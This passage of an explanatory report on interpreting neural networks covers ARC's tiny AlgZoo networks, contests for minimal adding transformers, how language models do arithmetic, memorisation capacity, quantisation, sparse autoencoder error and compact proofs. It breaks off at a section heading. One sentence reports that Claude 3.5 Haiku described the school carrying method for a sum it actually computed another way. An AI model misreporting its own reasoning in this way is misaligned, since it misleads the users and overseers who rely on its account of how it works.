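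3. The score for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, which equals y − x. The score for the second position is x − y.

For x = 3 and y = 5, the neurons hold 3 and 0, then 2 and 0. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network picks the first position, where the 3 is.

In the trained network, the weights balance only roughly. The difference between its two scores always has the form ax − by, with a and b positive, but the values of a and b depend on which neurons are active. This divides the plane of possible inputs into six wedges. In four of them, the network is right as long as the correct coefficient is larger. The line x = y runs through the other two, where a and b have to be almost equal, or the network would give wrong answers when x and y are close. ARC found that a and b agree there to about 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹).

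That is enough to calculate the error rate. In each of the two wedges, the line at which the network changes its answer is tilted away from x = y by about 1/4,096 of a radian, and the network is wrong only on inputs between that line and x = y. The two slivers together cover about 1/2,048 of a radian. The test inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the network should make one error in about 2π × 2,048 ≈ 13,000 inputs. The measured rate is very close to this. Estimating it by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

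| What ARC checked | Bits of surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of the 10 parameters | 10 |
| Whether each of 4 weights between the neurons is larger than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of a and b is larger in each of 4 wedges | 4 |
| That a and b agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ in 2 wedges | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

ARC considers it plausible that training used about 40 bits of optimisation, because it probably had to push a and b close together in those two wedges. Nobody measured this independently, so the claim of full understanding is partly a judgement. Still, the ten weights would take up 320 bits at 32 bits each, and "subtract one number from the other and look at the sign" is a very good description of what this network does.

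Checking every wedge soon becomes impossible, since the number of wedges can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence. The 32-parameter network reads three numbers with four neurons and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries in the network's weights to reduce the checks needed, and estimated its accuracy roughly as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands this network but is less sure than with the smaller one. It again used what it learned to build a better version by hand, which is right 99.99% of the time.

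### Five neurons out of sixteen

The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. Each neuron can be active or inactive at each of the ten steps, so there are up to 2¹⁶⁰ patterns of activity. Most can't occur, but there are still far too many to check one by one. ARC instead looked for neurons whose values have a simple meaning.

It found five, numbered 2, 4, 6, 7 and 1. The table gives their approximate values after the network has read 2, 5, 3 and 1.

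| Neuron | What it holds | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The largest number before the latest one | 5 |
| 4 | The amount by which the latest number raised the maximum | 0 |
| 7 | The largest number, minus the latest | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| 6 | The largest number if one leaves out the 3, minus the latest | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| 1 | The largest number if one leaves out the 5, minus the latest | 3 − 1 = 2 |

Zero also counts as a candidate for the maximum. The network can compute these values because ReLU(a − b) equals max(a, b) − b. The outputs of neurons 2 and 4 add up to the largest number so far. Neuron 7 subtracts the new number from that sum and applies the ReLU, which gives the new maximum minus the new number.

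Neuron 6 always leaves out the number just before the latest, and neuron 1 leaves out the number before that. Comparing them could help identify the second-largest number. Leaving out the 3 makes no difference, but leaving out the 5 lowers the value from 4 to 2. So 5 was the largest number, and the second-largest is 2 more than the latest number, 1, which makes it 3. A programmer wouldn't usually solve the problem this way, but the method is sensible.

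ARC extended the idea to design a network with 22 neurons that computes all ten of these "leave-one-out" maxima and is right 99% of the time. The trained network has only 16 neurons, so it can't give each part of this design its own neuron, and ARC found no match in the design for most of its neurons. Most of the eleven neurons that ARC did not explain have many strong connections to the others, unlike the five in the table. ARC also ignored the small errors in its approximations, which matter more for the more complicated neurons.

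The accuracies also show the mismatch. If one network is right on 99% of inputs and the other on 95.3%, they must disagree on at least 3.7%. Both must be right on at least 94.3%, so they agree at least that often. Judged only on its answers, ARC's design would have passed the 90% threshold for the RASP programs. The programmer's few lines would also have passed, because they agree with the trained network exactly when it is right. But the RASP researchers derived their programs from the networks' parts, whereas nobody has matched ARC's design or the programmer's lines to most of the trained network's neurons.

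ARC would accept less than full understanding. It has challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy from the weights at least as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to match because one run takes only about 2,900 multiplications. Ten thousand runs take about 29 million, which a laptop can do almost instantly, and they give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. A method that deduces the accuracy from the weights also has to match sampling on average over many altered copies of the network, since a single estimate could be right by luck. ARC would consider success a major research breakthrough.

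### What readers of AlgZoo added

Two readers made some progress in the comments on ARC's post. One studied neurons 1, 6 and 7 along with neuron 8, which ARC had not explained. The input each receives from the other neurons is close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest number appeared. This formula accounts for 99.2% of the variation in these inputs overall, but only about 95% in some subsets.

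This fits well with ARC's account. A neuron that leaves out the number from two steps ago holds the second-largest number if the largest appeared two steps ago, and otherwise holds the largest. A formula whose weights change with the age of the maximum would describe exactly this behavior. But the reader could only partly explain how the network's weights produce this pattern and had not looked at ten of the other neurons.

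The other reader, Martin Keane, simplified the inputs by setting every number except the two largest to zero, which raised the network's accuracy to 100%. He found that, with these inputs, the hidden state moves along a spiral with each step, and the output weights convert its angle into a position, like reading the time from a clock hand. A second, smaller signal shifts the answer from the position of the largest number to that of the second-largest. Switching off almost any neuron greatly reduced the accuracy.

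Jacob Hilton of ARC replied that Keane seemed to be getting close, and asked whether he could turn this into an estimate of the network's accuracy by deducing the patterns from the weights. Keane then worked out which neurons are active at each step. For a given pattern of active neurons, the network is linear, so its steps can be multiplied together into a single matrix. Each pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy has its own matrix, for a total of 90. One can calculate these matrices from the weights, but this reorganises the original 432 numbers without replacing them with something shorter.

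A more basic gap is that an account of the simplified case can't explain why the accuracy is 95.3% and not 100%. The network makes no errors when only the two largest numbers are present, so its errors on ordinary sequences must come from the other eight.

In a later comment, written by September 2026, Hilton called the readers' progress "fairly marginal" and said the challenge was not much closer to a solution. He didn't recall any other specific work on these networks in the preceding six months. ARC has done better with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that beats sampling on very wide networks with random weights. When ARC announced a public contest to improve on these methods, it said that they break down as networks get deeper. The second phase of the contest, according to AIcrowd's *Phase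 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, uses 16-layer networks and accepts entries until 17 October 2026. Random networks have learned no procedure, so good estimates for them don't show that anyone can find the procedure in a trained network.

The 432-parameter network may still have a short program. Only a few people have studied it, for a limited time, and they explained more neurons with each attempt. But their findings make it unlikely that the network runs the programmer's few lines with a little noise added. Even if ARC's conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can always match sampling is true, the estimate need not involve a simple program.

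### The smallest network that can add

The AlgZoo networks may be hard to read because they have more parameters than the task needs. The AdderBoard, a public contest run by Dimitris Papailiopoulos, shows how far people can shrink a network for one exact task. Entrants build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 random problems. The contest ranks networks with hand-chosen weights separately from networks that learned their weights from data.

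The contest began when Papailiopoulos asked two coding assistants to train the smallest network they could. Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters and Codex one with 1,644. By mid-April 2026, the smallest trained network on the board had 62 parameters and the smallest hand-coded one had 10, and both got every test problem right. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026), which credits Claude as co-author, reports a trained network with 57 parameters, though it was not on the board in April.

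Zarechnev compares his trained 57-parameter network with hand-coded networks of 36 to 40 parameters and calls the difference a "discoverability gap", meaning the extra parameters needed to find a solution by training. His ratio of 1.43 is out of date because it would be 5.7 against the 10-parameter network. But both ratios compare networks with different architectures, and both use parameter counts, which are not description lengths.

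The AdderBoard counts a number only once if several parts of the network share it, and it doesn't count fixed position encodings, the signals that tell a transformer where each token is. The 10-parameter network relies on an encoding that repeats every 19 positions. Someone had to choose that period, but the rules don't count it. Zarechnev leaves out ten frozen numbers for similar reasons. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* describes a rival contest that counts frozen parameters and most other stored numbers, so the two contests' scores aren't comparable. A parameter may also hold many digits. One hand-coded entry with 36 parameters uses 64-bit numbers, so its weights alone could contain up to 2,304 bits. A full description would also have to include the code that defines the architecture.

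Despite these reservations, the contest shows that training can miss much smaller solutions. The hard part of the task is carrying. To add 1 to 9,999,999,999, a network has to pass a carry through all ten digits, and such problems almost never come up at random. When Zarechnev trained 75-parameter networks with only a moderate share of problems that involve carries, about one run in ten learned to add. When he started with a larger share and reduced it on a fixed schedule, all three runs of a 74-parameter network succeeded. The difference is large, though the second result comes from only three runs.

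People also did much of the simplifying. Zarechnev started from a 242-parameter design, looked for weights that had become nearly equal or useless after training, built those regularities into the architecture, and trained again from random weights. After twelve rounds, the network represents the ten digits as evenly spaced points on an arc of a circle, which takes three numbers instead of twenty. It also uses a single matrix of ten numbers for three jobs. Gradient descent set the remaining 57 values, but the design already contained a good part of the program.

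Zarechnev can say what most parts of his network are for. For example, two neurons detect carries, and a version with only one neuron fails. But he does not deduce the network's accuracy from its weights, which ARC would require. The contest shows that small solutions exist and are hard to find by training, but a low parameter count does not establish whether the trained networks run a short program.

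### How language models add

Large language models can also add, although nobody designed them to. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four models, including two versions of Llama 3, on short problems such as 226 − 68. They replaced activations from one problem with activations from another to find the parts of the model that affect the answer, then examined the individual neurons in those parts. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, roughly 200 neurons in each later layer, about 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough for most of the model's performance on these problems.

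Many of these neurons follow simple rules of thumb. Some are active when a number in the problem lies in a certain range, others when the result does, and others when the result leaves a particular remainder when divided by a certain number. Each neuron raises the scores of the answers that fit its rule. Suppose that for 226 − 68 one neuron raises the scores of results from 150 to 180, another those that end in 8, and a third those below 165. Only 158 fits all three rules.

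Nikankin and colleagues tested whether the models depend on these rules by switching off the neurons whose rules applied to a given problem. This harmed the models' answers more than switching off the same number of other important neurons. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorised table of answers.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar with a different method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They trained a more readable substitute for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku and used it to trace which features influence which others. They also plotted when each feature is active across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, the model uses two paths at once. One estimates the rough size of the answer, and the other uses a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending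 in 9" to produce the final digit, 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1.

A method like this can be exact. Rounding each number to the nearest multiple of 5 changes it by at most 2, so the sum of the rounded numbers is at most 4 away from the true sum. That leaves nine consecutive candidates, no two of which end in the same digit, so the last digit identifies the true sum. For 36 + 59, rounding gives 35 + 60 = 95, so the sum lies between 91 and 99. Since 6 + 9 ends in 5, the sum must be 95. This program consists of a table of last digits and a short rule. Nobody has shown that Claude 3.5 Haiku follows exactly these steps, and its features for size overlap in less tidy ways.

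A collection of heuristics is a program if one can list the rules and say how the model combines them. The model roughly implements the program "find the rules that apply, add up their votes and choose the answer with the most", because switching off the neurons for a rule has the effect that the program predicts. Whether this program is short depends on how long the list of rules has to be. School addition handles numbers of any length with one small table and a carry, whereas a list of number ranges has to get longer to cover more numbers.

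Many of the rules may also be parts of one shorter rule. Someone who catalogued the 512 neurons of Nanda and colleagues' addition network one at a time could have listed hundreds of separate patterns, though five frequencies explain most of them. The evidence from language models suggests that they don't use the method taught in school, which can be written as a short program. It doesn't rule out a more compact description of what they do instead, so "without algorithms" is too strong.

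### One picture, two kinds of network

For addition, it is hard to tell whether the disorder comes from the task or from training. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that perform the same task, drawing a picture. Each network takes the coordinates of one point and outputs its colour, so running it on every point produces the whole image.

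Some of these networks come from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. Visitors chose the variations of a picture they liked, and the program made new variations by randomly changing the networks that drew them. Nobody was aiming for a particular result, and over many generations this produced a skull, a butterfly and an apple, among other things. Kumar and colleagues rewrote these networks in a standard layered form. They then used gradient descent to train networks with the same layers to draw the same pictures.

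The two networks produce practically the same image but compute it differently. Each neuron has a value at every point in the image, so its values can be displayed as a picture. In the evolved skull network, many of these pictures are orderly and symmetric, and they build up the skull in recognisable steps. Changing a single weight can open and close the mouth or make one eye wink while the rest of the skull stays intact. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular patches, and changing a weight usually distorts the whole image. Kumar and colleagues call this a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network handles what should be one thing, such as left-right symmetry, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other.

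The comparison between the evolved and trained skull networks is the most direct evidence that a well-organised solution can fit into the same architecture and still not be the one that gradient descent finds. Someone who had studied only the trained network and given up might have concluded that the picture itself was complicated. The evolved network shows that the picture has a simple structure, which the trained network doesn't seem to use.

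The comparison covers only three pictures, and the Picbreeder networks came from a long process in which people selected images that could be varied in interesting ways, which may well favour orderly networks. The trained networks had to reproduce only one fixed image, so nothing in their training rewarded representing the mouth as something that can move. A language model's training data contains the same regularities in a huge number of different texts, which might push the model toward reusing one mechanism for all of them. Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that large models have fractured representations as well. Their method shows only that the orderly network's description does not fit the trained skull network, which may still have a short description of its own.

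## How much of a large model cannot be shortened?

A language model has to store facts as well as carry out procedures, and facts can take up a lot of space even if the program that looks them up is very simple. Part of a large model's length may therefore come from stored facts rather than from hidden or disorderly procedures.

### A program and a table

Suppose a network has learned the birthdays of a million people, each drawn at random from 67,200 possible dates. A very short program can find a name and return the date next to it, but it also needs the list of dates. Picking out one date among 67,200 takes about 16 bits, so the list takes up about 16 million bits, or 2 megabytes. Random dates can't be compressed, so every program that gives the same million answers has to contain nearly all of those bits.

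A *two-part description* consists of a program that captures the regularities and a table of data that the program cannot shorten. Its total length is

|program| + |table|.

Now suppose the network has also learned where each person works, and everyone works at their employer's headquarters. If there are 263 employers, a list of 263 cities replaces a million separate entries. This adds a line to the program but makes the table much shorter. The best division between program and table has the smallest total length. Statisticians also choose models this way and call the method minimum description length. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) describes it as a trade-off between a model's complexity and the errors it leaves.

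Finzi and colleagues use the same idea to define epiplexity, but they divide a dataset rather than a network. They count facts that recur throughout the data as structure, because a model that has stored them predicts the data better. In a description of a network, these facts belong in the table, along with Lillicrap and Kording's facts about balloons.

### How many bits does a parameter hold?

The birthdays come from an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented up to 20 million people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Each person also had a working city, which depended only on the employer. They turned these facts into short biographies, with 50 possible sentences for each fact, and trained networks on them from scratch. The random facts come to about 48 bits per person. Allen-Zhu and Li used each network's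 accuracy to calculate the smallest number of bits it must have stored.

The networks stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training. This held for many sizes and several architectures, even for transformers without MLP layers. GPT-2-type networks stored about 1 bit per parameter when each fact had appeared only 100 times.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-2-style networks with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on data with no regularities. Each training sequence had 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, because 2¹¹ = 2,048, so a sequence carries 704 bits.

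Morris and colleagues measured how much a network had stored by calculating how many bits it would take to write down the sequences using the network's predictions. A token to which the network gives a probability of ½ takes 1 bit instead of 11. If every token in a sequence were predicted this well, the sequence would take 64 bits instead of 704, and the network would hold the other 640. They used larger and larger datasets until the total stored stopped rising. It levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, so a network with a million parameters could store the equivalent of about 5,100 sequences.

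The two results differ partly because the tasks do. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks had to learn facts that kept appearing in different words, whereas Morris and colleagues' networks could learn the sequences by rote. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris and colleagues' method but used random labels instead of random sequences, and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. Each figure is the amount that gradient descent stored in a particular set-up, and better training might store more.

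If results from small networks carry over to large ones, a model with 8 billion parameters could store between 2 gigabytes of arbitrary data, at 2 bits per parameter, and 3.6 gigabytes, at 3.6 bits. Its weights, at 16 bits each, fill 16 gigabytes, which is between four and eight times as much.

### Capacity is not content

These measurements show how much a network can hold when researchers fill it on purpose, not how much a particular network holds. The network from an earlier section that finds the most frequent character in a string has roughly 3 million weights. At 3.6 bits per parameter it could store more than a megabyte of random data, but what it learned fits into a three-line program.

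Unlike the networks in that experiment, a language model is trained on far more data than it could store. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes of text, which is roughly 2,000 times the 3.6 gigabytes calculated above. When they trained small networks on ordinary text, the networks memorised individual passages until they had almost no capacity left. With still larger datasets, the networks stored less about individual passages and got better at predicting new text. One explanation is that a network without room to store each passage separately has to share stored information between passages.

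This makes it plausible that large models use most of their capacity, but it doesn't show what they use it for. Allen-Zhu and Li found that useless text also takes up capacity. When the training data had seven parts useless text to one part useful text, and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the networks stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the useless text. When a special token marked the useful passages, they stored half as much. Allen-Zhu and Li also believe, but did not measure, that all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks comes to less than 14 billion bits, the capacity of a model with 7 billion parameters. That would be less than one bit per word.

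### Rounding the weights

Engineers shorten models by *quantisation*, which rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values. With 8 bits per weight there are 256 values, and with 4 bits there are 16. If the rounded network behaves almost like the original, it is an equivalent program, so the shortest equivalent program can be no longer than the rounded network.

| | Bits per parameter | For 8 billion parameters |
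|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weights | 16 | 16 GB |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 8 | 8 GB |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 4 | 4 GB |
| Random sequences (storage capacity) | 3.6 | 3.6 GB |
| Invented facts (storage capacity) | 2 | 2 GB |
| Weights with three possible values | 1.58 | 1.6 GB |

(The rows for rounded weights leave out some extra numbers that set the scale of the permitted values.)

Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the weights of networks that were already full of facts. At 8 bits the networks lost nothing, but at 4 bits their capacity fell from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. Morris and colleagues tested longer weights, training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. This doubled the length of the weights but raised the amount stored only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. At least half of the bits in a 16-bit weight therefore seem dispensable, even in a full network.

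Researchers disagree about how much further precision can be reduced. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) notes that some report little or no damage at very low precision and others severe damage. It attributes much of the disagreement to how they test the models. Studies that find severe damage often measure only the loss and don't always use the best rounding methods. *Bit-by-Bit* (2026) describes a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and 2-bit weights that reaches a perplexity of 11.02 on Wikipedia text, meaning it is on average about as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely ones. It clearly still works as a language model, but that figure alone doesn't show how much worse it is than the original. *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that the limit is 1.58 bits, enough for three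 values per weight. That claim concerns what such networks can express in principle, not how far one can round a given network.

Many of the most extreme results also come from training the network further while rounding its weights. This produces another network with similar abilities, and its length is an upper bound on the length of the original only if the two give nearly the same outputs.

Quantisation keeps every weight, so it can't find most of the short programs in this report. Even if we could round each of the 3 million weights in the network that finds the most frequent character to a single bit, 3 million bits would remain. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) treats rounding as one of several ways to compress a network and compares them with the *local learning coefficient*, which estimates how much the weights can change without raising the loss. In the Pythia family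 of language models, networks that were more complex by this measure were harder to compress. This supports the idea that compression removes unused freedom in the weights, but it doesn't show that what remains has no shorter description.

For an 8-billion-parameter model, 8 gigabytes is a fairly safe upper limit and 4 gigabytes is a less certain one. The lower limit depends on how many unpredictable facts the model gets right, and nobody has a reliable count for a model trained on ordinary text.

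### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Researchers can also study the residue by measuring how much of a model's activity remains after they have described everything they can. To describe activations, they usually use a *sparse autoencoder*, an auxiliary network with a dictionary of thousands of directions. For each activation, it selects a few directions, perhaps 60, and adds them up. The sum is close to the original activation but never equal to it.

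To find out whether the difference matters, researchers put the reconstruction back into the model in place of the activation and measure the loss. They often compare the increase in loss with the increase from deleting part of the model. Suppose the loss is 2.0 normally, 4.0 after the deletion and 2.2 with the reconstruction. The reconstruction raises the loss a tenth as much as the deletion does, so researchers say it recovers 90% of the loss. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports this measure for a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once, in a small model that writes children's stories. The crosscoder recovered more than 90% of the loss in the first layer but only 13% in the last. Its dictionary had only 1,536 directions, so a larger one might do better.

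A larger dictionary helps only up to a point, however. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) gives the formula that earlier researchers at OpenAI fitted to their results:

L = A·n^(−α) + B,

where L is the reconstruction error, n is the number of directions in the dictionary, and A, α and B depend on how many directions may be active at once. As n grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and B remains. B is the error that no dictionary of any size would remove, according to the fit. Allowing more directions at once changes B, but it also makes each description longer.

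Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined what this leftover error contains. If a dictionary lacks a direction that the model uses, the error should include the activation's component along that direction, and a simple linear formula could predict that component from the activation. In two sizes of Gemma 2, such formulas predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the dictionary. The predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, as expected if larger dictionaries fill in missing directions. The unpredictable part stayed about the same in the middle layers when the number of active directions was fixed.

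Engels and colleagues suspect that this second, "nonlinear" part is not made of missing directions. They trained a new sparse autoencoder on each part of the error. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its directions were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are small. Stronger evidence is that a better method of selecting directions reduced the total error by 3 to 5% but hardly reduced the nonlinear part.

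The nonlinear error also affects the model's performance. When Engels and colleagues added it back to the reconstruction, the loss improved roughly in proportion to its size. But some of this error may come from the sparse autoencoder rather than the model. The autoencoder selects directions nonlinearly, and in the case they tested, its own output predicted half of the nonlinear error.

Reported percentages of explained variance can also be misleading. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) point out that a few enormous values often dominate a model's activations, so that between 70 and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers lies along a single direction. A sparse autoencoder reproduces that direction almost perfectly, so it can score well even if it reproduces the rest poorly. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the rest makes up only about 0.11% of the variance. The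 autoencoder missed a third of that, or about 0.04% of the total, and so scored 99.96%.

Delisle and Tan found that, across the models they tested, an autoencoder with 64 directions active at a time left between 12 and 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. They then removed the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and added it back afterwards. This cut the unexplained variance in Qwen-2.5-7B by a third, from 33% to about 22%, but the improvement in the other models was less than 5%. So part of what looked like irreducible structure in Qwen was a side effect of the method, but most of the unexplained variance remained after the correction.

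### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

A sparse autoencoder's error measures what it fails to reproduce. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter measure that applies to a whole network. If you understand how a network works, you should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. The shorter the proof and the higher the accuracy it guarantees, the better your understanding.

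Researchers trained 151 tiny transformers to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one smaller, then copy what they attend to. For the input 5, 9, 8, 2, about 77% of the attention goes to the 9 and most of the rest to the 8, so the network answers 9.

The obvious proof runs the network on all 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. A shorter one uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Two different wrong numbers together can't do more harm than the worse of them would do alone, so it is enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers. To shorten the proof further, Gross and colleagues used the approximate rule for attention and stopped checking every combination. Their results, averaged over the networks and with rounded counts, include these:

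| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
| At most three different numbers | 34 million | 95% | 16,000 |
| Use the rule for attention | 2 million | 70% | 8,000 |
| Also simplify the attention matrix | 4 million | 68% | 4,000 |

The last column counts the numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour completely, if the proof's assumptions about its structure are correct. When nothing is explained, this is a table of 64 scores for each of the 17 million inputs. The shortest proofs leave far fewer numbers unexplained, but some still leave about half as many as the network's 8,320 weights, and others about as many. "Return the largest number" is an excellent equivalent program for this network, but proving that the network follows it still requires accounting for thousands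 of particular values.

### Why small errors keep proofs long

Suppose the right answer leads by 1, and a simplified account of the network ignores 1,000 small numbers, each of which raises or lowers the lead by 0.01. If their signs are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the lead typically changes by about 0.3. But if they all lowered the lead, it would fall by 10 and the answer would be wrong. A proof has to rule this out. Unless we know a rule that makes the numbers cancel, we have to check them one by one, which is the work the simplification was supposed to avoid.

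Gross and colleagues tried to simplify the attention matrix, the product of four smaller matrices, for a proof. One pattern in the product is about 620 times stronger than the next, so that pattern alone approximates the product very well. But when they simplified the four matrices separately and allowed for the worst combination of errors, the possible error became orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They call this problem "compounding structureless noise" and speculate that there is often no short explanation of why small errors fail to add up. They suggest settling for estimates of the typical case instead of guarantees for the worst case, which ARC's surprise accounting also allows.

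In at least one network, what looked like structureless detail turned out to have a simple form. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied relatives of the network that adds on a circle. The earlier account was weakest at the MLP layer. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron in this layer has its own angle φ, that these angles are spread almost evenly around the circle, and that a neuron's output uses twice its input angle. Adding up the neurons therefore approximates the area under a curve with many thin rectangles. The exact area is

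∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

where φ runs once around the circle. The right-hand side is the score for the answer c from the earlier section, multiplied by a constant. (The full score in these networks also has a factor that depends on the difference between a and b.)

The neurons' errors don't accumulate because the error of such a sum depends on the widths of the rectangles and the steepness of the curve. Yip and colleagues could calculate an upper limit on the layer's error in time proportional to its number of weights, without running it on every pair of inputs. They confirmed the pattern in another 150 networks.

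Progress elsewhere has been slower. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so one can check a network by trying all 14,400 pairs. Their proof ran three times faster than trying every pair and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They couldn't get a useful guarantee for any of the networks from previous explanations alone.

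All of these proofs required people to work out an explanation by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes how one could derive a proof automatically from a crosscoder. The proof treats each neuron as if only its strongest feature affected it, and counts the influence of all other features as error. For a whole model, the error is still so large that the proof guarantees nothing, although it gives a meaningful bound for a single MLP layer.

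In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied only about 30% of the input a neuron received from features. When the researchers penalised the input from the other features during training, the strongest feature's share rose to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error. The story-writing model had not changed, so a good part of the interaction between features came from how the first crosscoder described the model. Stronger penalties made the reconstructions worse, and at one setting they recovered only half as much of the loss in the second layer.

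### Knowledge, noise or undiscovered structure?

The residue could consist of facts, accidents of training, or procedures that nobody has recognised yet. In a large model it is probably a mixture of all three, but each should behave differently.

If a piece of the residue stores facts, damaging it should spoil particular answers and leave most others intact. A model trained on a larger number of unpredictable facts should also have more residue, up to its capacity. Testing a model on new text would separate memorised passages from general knowledge, but it wouldn't be enough to isolate the stored facts, because knowing the capital of France helps to predict new text just as knowing grammar does.

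If a piece is noise, we should be able to replace it with other random values of the same size without making the model worse. The nonlinear error of sparse autoencoders doesn't look like that kind of noise, because restoring it improves the loss. Engels and colleagues also discuss earlier experiments in which a sparse autoencoder's error did more damage than a random change of the same size. In later experiments, the difference disappeared when the random change pointed from one real activation towards another. So the error resembles ordinary differences between activations more than it resembles random disturbance.

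A better description reveals undiscovered structure when it shortens the residue by more than it adds to the program, as the integral does for Yip and colleagues' networks. Such a discovery can only show that some of the residue was structure. Without one, the remaining residue may or may not be structure.

Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could train two networks on the same biographies from different random starting weights, and a third on biographies with the same format but different facts. They could then measure how many bits it takes to describe one network to someone who already has another. Differences between the first two networks would be accidents of training, and any further difference from the third would come from the facts. Whatever all three share would be structure, including parts that nobody can explain yet. But networks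 with different starting weights arrange their neurons differently even if they compute the same thing, so researchers would first have to match up their parts well, or shared structure would look like noise.

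## If a short program fits a network, is it the only one?

If two short programs both fit a trained network, there may be nothing that makes one of them the right one, because the network has no source text. This differs from a compiled binary, which has one definite source text even if nobody can recover it.

### Clock and pizza

The network of Nanda and colleagues adds two numbers by turning them into angles and adding the angles, a method that researchers now call the "clock". Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, describe closely related networks that add in a different way:

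1. The network places both numbers on a circle, as in the clock method.
2. It takes the point halfway between them, which usually lies inside the circle.
3. It finds the line through the centre on which this midpoint lies, and each line belongs to one answer.

The table shows how this works on an ordinary clock face, where each hour is worth 30 degrees.

| Sum | Angles | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
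|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 3 = 6 | 90°, 90° | 90° | 1 |
| 2 + 4 = 6 | 60°, 120° | 90° | 0.87 |
| 1 + 5 = 6 | 30°, 150° | 90° | 0.5 |
| 8 + 10 = 6 | 240°, 300° | 270° | 0.87 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 30°, 210° | none | 0 |
| 2 + 8 = 10 | 60°, 240° | none | 0 |

All the pairs that add up to 6 have their midpoints on the line from 90° to 270°. Each such line runs through a pair of opposite slices, which gave the "pizza" its name. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line.

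The pizza's score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the clock's score. On the 59-hour clock that Zhong and colleagues used, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly opposite, so their midpoint is close to the centre and the first factor is small. The network compensates by using several circles with different frequencies, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not nearly opposite on another.

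To test this account, Zhong and colleagues reduced the network's input to a single circle. Its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and to zero for certain differences between a and b, as the pizza formula predicts. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores, while the clock formula explained about 75%. In a network that used the clock, accuracy on a single circle did not depend on the difference between a and b.

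The pizza network differed from the clock network in its attention layer, which the researchers had fixed to weight every position equally. The clock algorithm requires multiplication, which attention can do, while the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ReLUs compute easily. Other networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel or used more complicated methods.

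Looking inside the two networks was enough to tell which method each one used. So far, each network has one definite program.

### One algorithm or two?

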